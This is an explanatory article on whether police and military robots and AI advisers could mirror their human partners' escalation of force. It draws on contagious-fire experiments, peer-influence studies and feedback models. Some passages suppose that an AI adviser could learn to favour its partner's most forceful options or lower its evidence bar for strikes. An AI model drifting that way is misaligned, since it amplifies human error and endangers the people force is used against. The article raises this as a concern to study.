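# Robot and AI partners that copy human escalation in the use of force

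## What does it mean for a machine partner to copy a human's escalation?

Police forces and armies have begun to use robots and AI systems in work that may require force. Some of these machines enter buildings ahead of officers, some give advice, and a few patrol streets beside officers. A machine that works this closely with a person may start to copy that person's conduct, including escalation to force.

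In an invented example, a police officer on night patrol stops a man outside a closed shop. A wheeled robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and a pepper-spray nozzle stands beside her. The man puts a hand inside his coat. The officer shouts at him to show his hands and draws her pistol. The robot copies her escalation by rolling two metres closer, sounding an alarm and aiming the nozzle, although the man has not moved since he reached into his coat.

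Use of force means physical coercion by police or soldiers, from holding a person to killing. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, quoted by Yana Welinder in an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, defines it more loosely as the amount of effort police need to make an unwilling person comply. The *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* (2017), which eleven American police leadership and labour organisations wrote as a template for local rules, separates deadly force from less-lethal force. Deadly force creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury, and less-lethal force is any other physical effort to control or restrain a person or to overcome resistance. Under the policy's definitions, neither the officer nor the robot has used force yet. Escalation is a rise in the level of threat or force during an encounter or conflict,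 so both have escalated, because a drawn pistol and an alarm each raise the threat.

De-escalation means lowering the level of threat or force, for example by speaking calmly or giving someone more time and distance. The eleven organisations say its purpose is to make the threat less immediate, so that officers have more time, options and resources. Their list of techniques includes persuasion and stepping back to a better position, but also warnings and "command presence". A manufacturer could therefore present a robot that rolls forward and issues a loud warning as a de-escalation tool. Whether the robot de-escalates depends on whether it gives the man more time and distance, and in the encounter above he loses both.

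A machine partner is a robot or AI system that works with a person on a task in which force may be used. It mirrors its human partner when it raises or lowers its own force, alarm or advice because the person has done so. Suppose a man puts his hand in his coat, an officer becomes alarmed, and her robot rolls forward. The robot may have been copying the officer or responding to the man. To find out, one would have to replay the encounter with the man's movements unchanged and the officer calm. If the robot still rolled forward, it was responding to the man rather than copying her. Footage of one real incident will rarely show whether a robot was mirroring, since officer and robot face the same man in the same few seconds. A robot that advances because the officer pressed a button is obeying a command rather than mirroring her.

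### The act, the judgement and the tone

The robot might copy only the officer's act, readying its nearest equivalent when she readies a weapon. It can do this without assessing the man. A machine that had learned from recordings in which one drawn weapon tends to follow another could behave this way.

The robot might instead copy the officer's judgement that the man is dangerous. Its behaviour may not change at first, but a higher estimate of danger can affect how close it stays, what it advises and what it reports to the dispatcher. Some copying of this sort is sensible, because the officer may have seen a knife handle that the camera missed. But it becomes a problem when she takes the robot's alarm as confirmation. Suppose she glimpsed something dark and wasn't sure what it was, while the robot detected nothing except her pistol. When the robot raises an alarm, she concludes that its thermal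 camera has found a gun, and so she counts her own uncertain glimpse as two pieces of evidence.

Third, the partner could copy the officer's tone. A robot that raises its volume when the officer shouts adds no physical force, but the man now has two voices giving him orders. An adviser that works in text or speech could do the same by dropping its caveats and giving short warnings once the officer becomes terse. These three kinds of copying can occur separately. For example, a robot's estimate of danger could climb without a bystander noticing, because its voice stays level.

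### Steered robots

How much a machine can copy a human's escalation depends on how much it decides for itself. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) describes a scale. At one end, an operator controls every movement remotely, perhaps with help such as automatic collision avoidance. Further along, an operator sends the robot to a place, watches its progress and can override it. At the far end, the operator sets a general goal and the robot carries it out, as some patrol robots do without supervision. The same robot can be at different points on the scale for different tasks. For mirroring, it is enough to distinguish an adviser that only speaks, a robot that a person steers, and a robot that chooses some of its actions itself.

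Human operators mostly steer the robots that police send into armed standoffs. Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, reported that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, a four-legged robot, according to its maker, Boston Dynamics. Spot can carry out inspections and some missions autonomously, but a police operator guides it with a tablet while watching live video, and makes the decisions. The New York Police Department's policy on its tactical robots, *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), covers a robot dog with a top speed of 3.5 miles an hour and the PackBot, a tracked robot with an arm.

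In March 2024, Massachusetts troopers steered a robot dog named Roscoe through a house in Barnstable after someone fired at police. The suspect knocked the robot over twice and then shot it three times (Fortune, 2024). Police later used tear gas and made an arrest. Roscoe did not use force in response to the gunfire, and no officer was standing where the robot was.

Operators have also applied force through robots. During an almost two-hour standoff in Texas, an operator released tear gas from a robot into the suspect's room and then drove the robot over him as he lay on the ground, according to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*. Schneier's *Robot Police Officers* describes a gentler case from June 2026, in which Sacramento deputies used a drone with a strong magnet to pull a knife from the hand of a man in a garage. Isaacs and colleagues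 wrote that police rarely used force through robots as of 2023. Their first example is from 2016, when Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives.

When a person fully controls a robot, only the operator can copy someone else's escalation. For example, contagious fire, in which shooting by one officer makes other officers more likely to shoot, could in principle lead the operator of an armed robot to fire its weapon.

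### Robots that choose some of their actions

American robots with more freedom of action have mostly worked as guards. They follow a route on their own, record video, raise alerts and in some cases read number plates, while people decide how to respond. Their numbers have been falling. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published with the non-profit newsroom Proof News, counted at least 21 security-robot deployments since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* reported the count in August 2026.

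The reasons for cancellation are relevant to how such a machine would behave in a tense encounter. Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial of a park robot after less than ten months, and a city spokeswoman said it had identified no criminal incidents. At San Antonio's airport, a robot on trial responded poorly when a door alarm sounded. In Tempe, Arizona, a robot ordered an onlooker to leave the premises, and he outwitted it on video. On his later visits, the robots would only stop, face him and roll on slowly. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI decision systems do well in narrow conditions but can fail badly in situations outside their training data. A street confrontation involves many such situations. A robot that cannot interpret a person's behavior might do better to rely on the officer, and that reliance is one way it could come to mirror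 the officer's escalation.

Chinese cities are moving in the other direction. According to a report on Newsgd, a Guangdong news site, Chengdu put four-legged, wheeled and humanoid robots on patrol beside human officers in June 2025. A traffic robot in Hangzhou spots e-bike riders without helmets and politely warns them by itself, but it has no gun and cannot arrest anyone, according to CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

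The real machine closest to the one outside the shop is the RT-G, a large ball-shaped robot. It already patrols with officers and uses facial recognition, according to eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026). Its equipment includes a net gun, tear gas, grenades and sound devices, according to heise online's *Fighting crime*. The same article reports that when the robot recognises a wanted person, it either informs officers or subdues the person with those weapons. The article describes what the robot can do and doesn't report any arrest it has made. If software does control the weapons, the RT-G has everything it would need to copy an officer's act.

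### Advisers, from the body camera to the target list

Police already carry a simple adviser. Axon (2025), the company that makes many police body cameras, announced a voice assistant that runs on the camera, translates speech and answers general questions. A related tool, Policy Chat, answers questions from a department's rulebook. It makes no decisions, and Axon excludes emergency decisions and high-risk situations from its intended use. A former police commander who spoke to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) worried that officers would half-listen to it while dealing with a victim. His objection suggests that any spoken adviser, whether it urges restraint or escalation, could add only so much in the seconds when someone draws a weapon.

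Kristin Cook and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, have proposed a far more ambitious idea in the magazine Domestic Preparedness. Their "digital police officer", or D-PO, is software that officers use through their patrol cars and phones. In their fictional example, it has worked with an Officer Miller for five years. It watches drone footage of a robbery scene, finds a man who matches the description and asks Miller whether she wants to try to apprehend him. It arranges backup with other officers' D-POs, offers three ways to make the arrest with a risk assessment for each, and takes over the driving when she tells it to.

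Cook and colleagues argue that a machine becomes a teammate rather than a collection of tools when it can observe, communicate and act. They leave critical decisions to the human, so D-PO may stop the car at a red light but may not decide to pursue the suspect. It is therefore mainly an adviser, though it can act on its own in driving and coordination. D-PO would also learn the habits of its partner, Miller, to predict what she will need, and this could lead it to mirror her escalation. A system that learns she likes to drive during a pursuit could also learn that she tends to pick the most forceful of three options and begin to list that one first. Cook and colleagues do not propose this, but nothing in their outline would obviously prevent it, since Miller would still make every critical decision.

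D-PO remains a concept. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, obtained PNNL's emails and slides through a records request and found that only one police department, in Alliance, Nebraska (population 8,150), had written to the laboratory's contact address after an article about D-PO. EFF warned that an officer could blame the software's recommendation after a preventable shooting. Cook and colleagues called automated driving in a police car "a long way off" and automatic monitoring of live drone video "not a near-term capability". The second estimate now looks dated, since Officer.com's report *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026) describes a product that analyses live camera feeds and picks out possible incidents as they happen.

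Military AI advisers are much further into use. The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military, gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how software and people divide the work. Computer-vision software finds possible targets and draws a yellow box around each, and human analysts check the labels. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike, taking account of time, distance and fuel. A person then chooses one and orders the strike.

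The pace of strikes makes it harder for humans to give that approval carefully. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about one every four minutes, day and night, although many officers would have shared the work. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to a panel discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London institute, told a newspaper that approval could become a formality. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it was unclear exactly how the military was using the system.

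On the first day of the war, a US missile strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment pointed to maps that still showed the site as part of a base. Klare considers any role for AI unproven, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was more likely to be the cause.

Amaral worries that people will follow the machine. In mirroring, the machine would follow people, and there is at least one way this could happen with Maven. Klare reports that after a strike the system can review the damage and produce a new target list within minutes. If the software also learned from earlier approvals to accept weaker evidence for the next list, its advice to commanders would reflect their own readiness to strike. There is no public evidence that Maven learns this way.

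### No recorded case so far

No published experiment or reported incident appears to show a robot increasing its force, alarm or threat because its human partner had done so. The closest studies cover other situations. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot advised people in a simulated drone mission on whom to kill, so the machine influenced the person. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) concerns a robot that acts against an attacker and has no partner to copy. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, examined the ethics of robots that use violent force on people, an older debate about the machine's own conduct. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the existing evidence as limited even on the broader subject of how soldiers interact with AI.

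The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that the danger is small. Robots steered by people could not have produced a case, and guard robots seldom met violence and usually had no means of using force. The concern therefore rests on indirect evidence. Studies of police officers measure how people affect one another's use of force. Mathematical models show when action and reaction would escalate. Machine-learning research shows how systems pick up human choices from recorded examples, and tests of language models measure whether their answers lean towards a user's views. Experiments on human-machine teams measure what people do after a machine advises them. Measuring mirroring directly would require a trial with a real robot in which the officer's conduct changes and the suspect's does not.

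## Do human partners already escalate one another?

In *An experimental test of the contagious fire thesis in policing*, John DeCarlo, Eric Dlugolenski and David Myers (2024) ran this kind of trial with human partners instead of a robot. They showed police officers the same filmed suspect and varied only whether the officers' colleagues opened fire. The experiment is the most direct evidence that one partner's use of force can increase another's. The subjects were people firing blanks, so the experiment cannot show what a machine would do, but it does measure a human habit that a machine could pick up if it learned from police encounters.

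### Gunfire from colleagues

The project began when a police chief in Farmington, New Mexico, wanted to understand a shooting in which several of his officers had fired. He found little research and, according to Police Chief Magazine, contacted DeCarlo. The team tested 169 officers from 11 departments in New Mexico, Arizona, Colorado and Nevada.

Dlugolenski, a former police sergeant, described the set-up in *Contagious Fire*, an episode of the podcast Police In-Service Training. The researchers told each officer that the study was about reaction times and that any of about five scenarios might come up. Two other officers, secretly working for the researchers, posed as bored participants who wanted to get back on the road. The researchers then used a dispatch script to tell all three that they were looking for a suicidal man, possibly armed, who wanted a shootout with police.

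The officer stood between the two colleagues in front of a life-sized video, which lasted 11 seconds according to a summary by Tactical Science. In the video, the man walked away, turned quickly, reached to his right side with both hands and raised a mobile phone to his chest. In randomly chosen sessions, each colleague fired three blanks as the phone came out, and in the others both held their fire. The officer had ten blanks and was free to shoot or not.

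The share of officers who shot the man was 49% when the colleagues held their fire and 92% when the colleagues fired. The researchers' headline figure is that officers were over 11 times more likely to fire, but the abstract of a follow-up by Dlugolenski et al. makes clear that this refers to odds. The odds are the share who fired divided by the share who did not, and they rose from about 1 to 1 (49/51) to about 11.5 to 1 (92/8). The chance of firing nearly doubled, which is still a very large effect for a single change in the scene.

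In the researchers' statistical model, officers also fired about 72% more rounds when their colleagues fired. Tactical Science gives raw averages for officers who fired of 1.13 rounds when colleagues did not fire and 3.21 when they did, which would be a rise of 184%. The raw figures would be closer to the model's if those averages include officers who never fired. The average per shooter would then rise from about 2.3 rounds to 3.5, or roughly 50%.

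A simulator makes this comparison possible because the suspect moves the same way every time. Random assignment also keeps officers from choosing like-minded partners. But the officers faced no real danger and could not retreat, and the script had led them to expect a gunfight. Almost half fired at a man with a phone even without prompting from colleagues. Gunfire might have had a smaller or larger effect in a calmer scenario, and the experiment does not show how often contagious fire occurs on the street.

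It also leaves open why the officers fired. A colleague's shot can startle an officer, but it is also information, because the colleague may have seen a gun. The podcast's host, Scott Phillips, asked Dlugolenski whether a partner's shot justifies an officer in firing too. Dlugolenski replied that each officer needs an independent reason. The sound of shots is a weak reason to fire if the suspect's hands are up and empty.

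The killing of Amadou Diallo in New York in 1999 shows how reasonable the inference can seem at the time. As Phillips tells it, one officer mistook Diallo's wallet for a gun, shouted a warning and fired, while another stumbled backwards. Two more officers heard the shots, saw their colleague fall and concluded that Diallo had shot him. The four officers fired 41 rounds at Diallo, who was unarmed.

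Training may also contribute. Officers usually practise on a range where everyone fires at the same signal, and Tactical Science suggests that this teaches them to treat other people's shots as a cue. It proposes having one trainee fire when he should not, so that the others practise holding back. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the habit comes from a pattern in the officers' practice sessions that software could also learn from recordings. Older officers did fire fewer rounds in the experiment. Dlugolenski also had the impression that sergeants talked more and gave the others tasks.

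Officers rarely said they had followed anyone. In the follow-up, Dlugolenski and colleagues analysed written accounts from the same 169 officers. Unprompted, 94.4% did not mention their colleagues' influence, and of those whom the researchers asked about it, 69.1% denied it. Many of the denials may be true, because about half of the officers would probably have fired anyway. Still, an investigator who relied on officers' reports, or an AI system that learned from them, would find almost no contagious fire.

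### Shootings on the street

Earlier field evidence, however, suggests that police officers do not prompt one another to shoot. Michael White and David Klinger published the first empirical study of contagious fire in 2012, using records of 808 shootings by Philadelphia police from 1970–78 and 1987–92. They found that the conditions they considered necessary for contagion, such as several officers firing several shots, rarely occurred. Where those conditions did occur, they found no evidence of contagion.

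The two results can both be right. Contagion could not have occurred in most of the police shootings in the Philadelphia records, whereas DeCarlo and colleagues built a scene in which it could. Shooting records, like footage of a single incident, also seldom show whether the second officer to fire was reacting to the man or to the first officer.

In a newer study, *The Killing Cascade*, Justin Nix and Ian Adams analysed 3,715 police shootings in Texas and California. Each additional officer who fired was associated with a 3.14 percentage point increase in the risk that the person police fired at died. They estimate that one fewer officer firing in each multi-officer shooting would have prevented 138 deaths over about a decade. That estimate assumes that the extra officers caused the extra deaths, but some of the link may exist because more dangerous incidents draw more officers and more gunfire.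 The data also do not show who fired in response to whom.

Officers sometimes resist the pressure of contagious fire and hold back when a colleague shoots. *Shooting and Holding Fire in Police Work* (2022) examined the decisions of 82 officers in incidents where some fired and others did not. The presence and actions of other officers notably influenced these decisions, as did the role each officer had taken at the scene.

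### Influence over weeks and years

A partner can also affect how an officer uses force long after the two have parted. This effect is harder to study because officers who get on well may have had similar habits from the start, and officers who work the same streets meet the same dangers. Either could make two officers' records look alike even if neither influenced the other.

Holz, Rivera and Ba (2023) avoided both problems in *Peer Effects in Police Use of Force*, a study of Chicago police. The city's police academy admits recruits in the order of a random lottery, so recruits do not choose their classmates, and classmates mostly go to different districts after training. The researchers studied cases in which a suspect injured an officer. They compared that officer's former classmates elsewhere in the city with other officers in the classmates' own districts, before and after the injury.

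In the following week, the former classmates were 7% more likely to use force and 10% more likely to injure a civilian, and they drew more complaints about false arrests and improper searches. The effect disappeared within two weeks, which Holz and colleagues take as a sign of an emotional reaction. They also tested whether officers were copying their classmates' use of force and found no evidence of it. The Chicago result is therefore about alarm spreading among people who know one another. It gives little reason to expect the same from a robot, unless the robot takes its estimate of danger from an officer shaken by a friend's injury.

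Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart (2019) studied misconduct among about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police between 2011 and 2014. A 10% rise in peers' earlier misconduct raised an officer's own later misconduct by 8%. To separate peer influence from similarity between peers, they used the changes in peer misconduct that occur when officers move between groups. This works only if such moves are unrelated to how an officer was already going to behave. If managers tend to send troubled officers to troubled teams, the 8% estimate is too high. Misconduct also includes much more than the use of force.

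Studies in Dallas have reached mixed conclusions. Simpson and Kirk (2022), in *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, objected that peers in the London study shared a line manager but might never have worked together. They instead linked 3,475 Dallas officers through the emergency calls they had answered together, using more than 1.1 million incidents from 2013 and 2014. Officers who had worked with previously disciplined colleagues were no more likely to be disciplined themselves. The model accounted for each officer's own proneness to misconduct and the neighbourhoods they patrolled, but Simpson and Kirk do not present their estimates as causal.

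Their null result is weak evidence about force, because most of the recorded misconduct was internal, such as breaking the sick-leave policy, and only 115 officer-days involved misconduct towards the public. *Peer Influence and Use of Force* used the same kind of joint responses in Dallas but measured physical force. Officers who had worked with forceful colleagues were more likely to use force later, but an officer was less likely to use it when forceful colleagues were present at the same incident.

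Division of labour could explain that second finding. If one officer wrestles a suspect to the ground, the other may not need to touch him. The study compared incidents with similar circumstances, which removes some differences between dangerous and quiet calls, but it did not assign partners at random. It still suggests that a forceful partner can have opposite effects at different times, and a robot designer would need to know which effect a machine had learned.

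Studies of firearm use show a similar split. Ouellet and Hashimi's *Officer networks and firearm behaviors* found that New Jersey officers with more exposure to colleagues who had drawn, pointed or fired guns were less likely to do so themselves. *The influence of workplace friendships on firearm use*, by Ouellet, Hashimi and colleagues, followed more than 1,500 officers in one large department over time. It found that officers' firearm use moved towards that of their friends, after allowing for individual traits and situations. Neither study assigned colleagues at random, so some unmeasured difference between officers could still explain the patterns.

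The clearest evidence of lasting influence comes from field training, the months when a new officer patrols with an experienced one. *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force* (Adger, Ross and Sloan, 2023) relies on the fact that Dallas recruits have no say in who trains them. Commanders send recruits to divisions according to staffing needs and pair them with trainers there without regard to academy performance, so the pairing within a division is close to random.

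The researchers measured how often each trainer had used force, adjusting for the neighbourhood, the time and the type of call. Recruits whose first trainer's rate was one standard deviation (138%) higher later used force 12% more often. The difference lasted at least two and a half years.

Adger and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the effect. The recruits of forceful trainers did not make more arrests overall or spend longer on calls, and the effect did not depend on having seen the trainer use force during those months. The researchers conclude that these recruits have a lower threshold for using force on any given call. They seem to adopt their trainers' way of judging situations rather than copy a particular act. A machine that spent months adapting to one officer, like the proposed D-PO, would have a similar opportunity to adopt that officer's judgment, but the Dallas study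 cannot show that it would do so.

### Partners who hold each other back

A human partner can also reduce force. No officer in the simulator experiment faced the man alone, so part of the gap between 49% and 92% may come from the two calm colleagues, whose silence could have led the officer to think there was no need to shoot. Measuring how much of the effect was escalation and how much was restraint would require a third group of officers without partners.

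Officers often fail to restrain a more senior colleague. When Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes in Minneapolis in 2020, three other officers looked on, two of them rookies. Simpson and Kirk note that Chauvin had worked as a training officer despite a history of complaints. Many departments now require officers to try to stop a colleague's excessive force, a rule known as a duty to intervene, and some also train them to do it.

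The best-known training began in New Orleans, where the police department created Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC) after several incidents, some involving excessive force. EPIC, described in *Sergeant Coffee Needs You*, teaches officers to step in when a colleague is about to make a mistake or commit misconduct, partly as a way of looking after the colleague. A national programme, Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE), grew out of it. Georgetown Law, which hosts ABLE, says on its *General Questions* page that EPIC made a positive difference, and cites the testimony of New Orleans officers and leaders as evidence.

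Independent measurements have been less encouraging. Baltimore gave its officers EPIC training between November 2020 and April 2021. The Police Foundation's *An Evaluation on the Impact of Active Bystandership Training* compared monthly figures from before and after the training, adjusting for the numbers of officers, arrests and Covid cases. Officers liked the course and said they felt more willing to intervene. Use of force was already falling before the training and fell no faster than that trend afterwards, while complaints kept rising.

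The pandemic and the protests after Floyd's death happened in almost the same months, and the evaluators had no comparable untrained group. They could have missed a real benefit, especially since a successful intervention leaves no use-of-force report.

New Jersey provided a larger test. From late 2020, the state rewrote its use-of-force policy, began publishing force data and required all officers to take both ABLE and a de-escalation course. *Examining Police Reforms in New Jersey* (Corsaro, Isaza and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 500 departments and about 31,000 officers. It found no consistent reduction in force, injuries or complaints, and the results varied by place and method of analysis. Because ABLE was one of several reforms, the evaluation cannot isolate its effect. Still, a very large and reliable effect of peer intervention would be hard to reconcile with these results.

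Georgetown University's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) Project* describes a randomised trial that assigns groups of officers to training or to a comparison group, then tracks use of force and complaints. The university lists the trial as in progress, although more than 400 agencies have already adopted ABLE. For now, there is better evidence that officers can push one another towards force than that a course can teach them to prevent it. Unlike a rookie, a robot programmed to object would have no career to protect, but an officer might find it easier to ignore.

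### Dogs that alert where the handler expects

Police already work with a nonhuman partner that is very attentive to people, the detection dog. It sniffs for drugs or explosives and signals a find, for example by sitting or barking. In the United States, a trained dog's alert can give police legal grounds for a search. If the dog is reacting only to its handler's suspicion, the handler counts the same suspicion twice, as the officer outside the shop did with her robot's alarm.

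In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer tested 18 dog-handler teams. Each team searched four areas twice, for a total of 144 searches. None of the areas contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong. The researchers told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a target scent. One area had only the paper, one had only hidden food and toys to attract the dogs, one had both, and one had neither.

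Handlers reported 225 alerts, and only 21 searches produced none. The average number of alerts was about the same in all four areas, so the paper markers mainly affected where alerts occurred. In the marked areas, alerts clustered at the markers, and the handlers' beliefs influenced the location of alerts more than the sausages and tennis balls did. Searches without any alert were more common in the areas without markers.

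Defenders of police dogs have objected that the researchers deceived the handlers, who would not normally hear in advance exactly where a scent was. They also point out that a test with no real target cannot show how often dogs find drugs. Both points limit what we can conclude from the experiment about ordinary searches, though police often search a car because they already suspect the driver.

A more serious problem is that the handlers themselves announced the alerts. A dog may have picked up a glance or a pause from its handler and signalled at the paper, which would be mirroring, or it may have done nothing unusual and the handler read an alert into its behaviour. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Observers who do not know what the handler believes would have to score the dog's behaviour from video. A test of a police robot could use the robot's own logs in the same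 way.

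## When does copying make force spiral?

People can escalate even when they are trying to return exactly the force they received. Shergill, Bays and colleagues showed this in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003) with six pairs of volunteers. Each volunteer rested a left index finger in a mould, under a force sensor. A motor began each trial by pressing one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram letter. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds. The researchers had told each person to return the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

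The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38% a turn. Eight rises of that size would multiply a force by about 13, taking it from 0.25 newtons to 3.3. The researchers measured an average increase of 3.2 newtons over eight turns.

### Why people press too hard

A second experiment, with 12 other people, suggests why. The motor pressed each person's left finger, and the person then tried to reproduce that force on the same finger. People pressed too hard when they used their right hand directly, but came much closer to the original force when they used a joystick that controlled the motor.

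Shergill and colleagues attribute the difference to how the brain predicts touch. The brain weakens the sensation it expects from the body's own movement, so that touches from outside stand out. A person's own push therefore feels about half as strong as it is, and the person presses harder to compensate. Two children who each insist that the other hit harder may both be accurately reporting what they felt. A joystick breaks the familiar link between moving one finger and feeling pressure on another, so the brain doesn't make this prediction.

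Other laboratories have since repeated the finding. In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, Valè, Tomić and colleagues (2025) analysed several datasets, including one from 121 people, to test whether the brain subtracts a fixed amount from the sensation or reduces it in proportion to the force. The data clearly favoured a proportional reduction. As force escalates, the error therefore grows with it instead of adding the same number of newtons at every turn.

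The volunteers pressed fingertips in a laboratory, with no anger or danger. An officer doesn't feel a shout or a drawn pistol as pressure on her skin, so this mechanism cannot explain most police escalation. But Krakovsky's *More Tit Than Tat* describes a similar pattern without touch. In experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar, one player decided how to divide something with another, and then they swapped roles. Players who thought they had received a greedy split were less generous in their turn, and selfishness grew with each exchange.

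A machine with an accurate force sensor can avoid this error. Suppose a robot replaced one person in each pair and returned exactly the force it measured. If the human still pressed 38% too hard, the force would reach about 0.9 newtons after eight turns instead of 3.3. A robot that copies a person loses this advantage. If an officer pushes a man 38% harder than she means to, a robot that accurately measures and copies her push will also push 38% too hard.

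### A model with an officer, a robot and a subject

Loop gain is the factor by which one full round of action and reaction multiplies force. Force grows when the loop gain is above 1 and dies away when it is below 1. In the finger experiment, each turn multiplied the force by about 1.38 and a full round took two turns, so the loop gain was about 1.38 × 1.38, or 1.9.

A simple model shows how a copying robot changes the loop gain of a police encounter. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its values. It also puts shouting, grabbing and aiming a weapon on a single scale of force, which real encounters do not have. Each round has three steps:

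- The officer uses force h. The robot copies a share m of it, so the robot's force is r = mh.
- The subject answers their combined force with resistance b(h + r), which equals b(1 + m)h.
- The officer answers with a times that resistance, so her force in the next round is ab(1 + m)h.

The loop gain is therefore ab(1 + m). Suppose ab is 0.8, as it would be if the man resists with 80% of the force he meets and the officer responds with force equal to his resistance. The table sets the officer's starting force at 1.

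| Share the robot copies (m) | Loop gain | Officer's force after five rounds | Officer and robot together after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.49 | 3.73 |

With no copying, the encounter calms down, and the officer's force falls to a third of its starting level. If a robot copies half of her force, the same encounter spirals, and her own force grows to 2.5 times its starting level. The tipping point is m = 0.25. Neither she nor the man has become more aggressive in temperament, since a and b have not changed.

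That tipping point, 1/(ab) − 1, depends on the people. If ab were 0.5, the robot could copy nearly all of the officer's force without starting a spiral. If ab were 0.95, copying a little over 5% would be enough to start one. A manufacturer could therefore test a robot beside calm officers, find no problem, and sell it to a department where the same setting causes a spiral. The model leaves out direct influence between officers, such as contagious fire, which would raise the gain.

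The first row of the table describes a partner that restrains escalation. A robot cannot apply negative force, so m = −0.25 stands for conduct that cancels a quarter of the effect of the officer's force on the man, perhaps by giving him more room. The robot would have to do more of this as she became more forceful, which is the opposite of mirroring. A neutral robot would leave the loop gain between the two people unchanged. If that gain were 1.9, as in the finger experiment, the robot would have to cancel almost half of the officer's force to stop the growth. Keysar drew a similar lesson from his games. He told Krakovsky that undoing a negative action means going "beyond reciprocating in kind".

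### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, used the same kind of reasoning about countries. He began to write the causes of war as equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. With x and y as the armaments of two nations, the equations are:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g₁

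dy/dt = lx − βy + g₂

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two nations' armaments change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's weapons. The terms with α and β represent restraint, which Richardson attributed to fatigue and expense, and g₁ and g₂ are standing grievances. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, derives the condition for a stable balance, αβ > kl. Dividing by αβ gives (k/α)(l/β) < 1. Each fraction is how many arms one nation would eventually add for every unit the other holds, so their product is a loop gain. If the first nation had a partner that copied a share m of its arms, l would become l(1 + m), as in the police model.

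The police model lacks grievance terms, which add force that doesn't depend on what the other side does. Suppose the officer uses one extra unit of force every round, whatever the man does, because she has to arrest him. With a loop gain of 0.8, her force settles at 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 units, instead of dying away. A robot that copies only an eighth of her force raises the gain to 0.9, and her force settles at 10 units. Copying can thus double the force in an encounter without starting a spiral.

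Richardson's work also shows why testing people and machines in pairs may not be enough. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair is stable. By analogy, an officer and a suspect might calm down when only the two of them are present, and so might a robot and a suspect, but all three together might not.

Evidence for the equations is thin, even for countries. Richardson tested them on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted the yearly increase against the total and had only four points, which lay close to a straight line whose slope implied an unstable race. Smith adds that budgets can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, and that later studies found limited evidence of stable action and reaction between countries' military spending.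 Richardson's model also leaves out the decision to go to war, and the police model leaves out the decision to pull a trigger.

Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They therefore describe a careful government poorly, but perhaps fit a machine that reacts automatically better.

Richardson also tried a version in which each nation reacts only to the gap between the other's arms and its own. This version is always stable, because a nation stops reacting once its arms match the other's. He rejected it as a full account because arms races do happen. The finger experiment suggests that people who only want to match each other can still escalate by misjudging what counts as equal.

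### Faster reactions

Loop gain determines whether force grows, and the length of a round determines how quickly. At a gain of 1.2, force doubles in about four rounds. A supervisor has about 11 seconds to step in before it doubles if each round takes three seconds, but less than four seconds if each round takes one. Faster rounds do not raise the gain, and when the gain is below 1, they make the force die away sooner.

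A robot can shorten a round by responding to the officer at once, but the officer and the man still need time to react. The danger is greater when machines face other machines, because no human reaction slows the exchange. In a wargame run by RAND, an American research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. The result reflects what the designers and players considered plausible rather than how real weapons behave. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks to stability between states, along with the loss of "human firebreaks", the points at which a person could stop an escalation.

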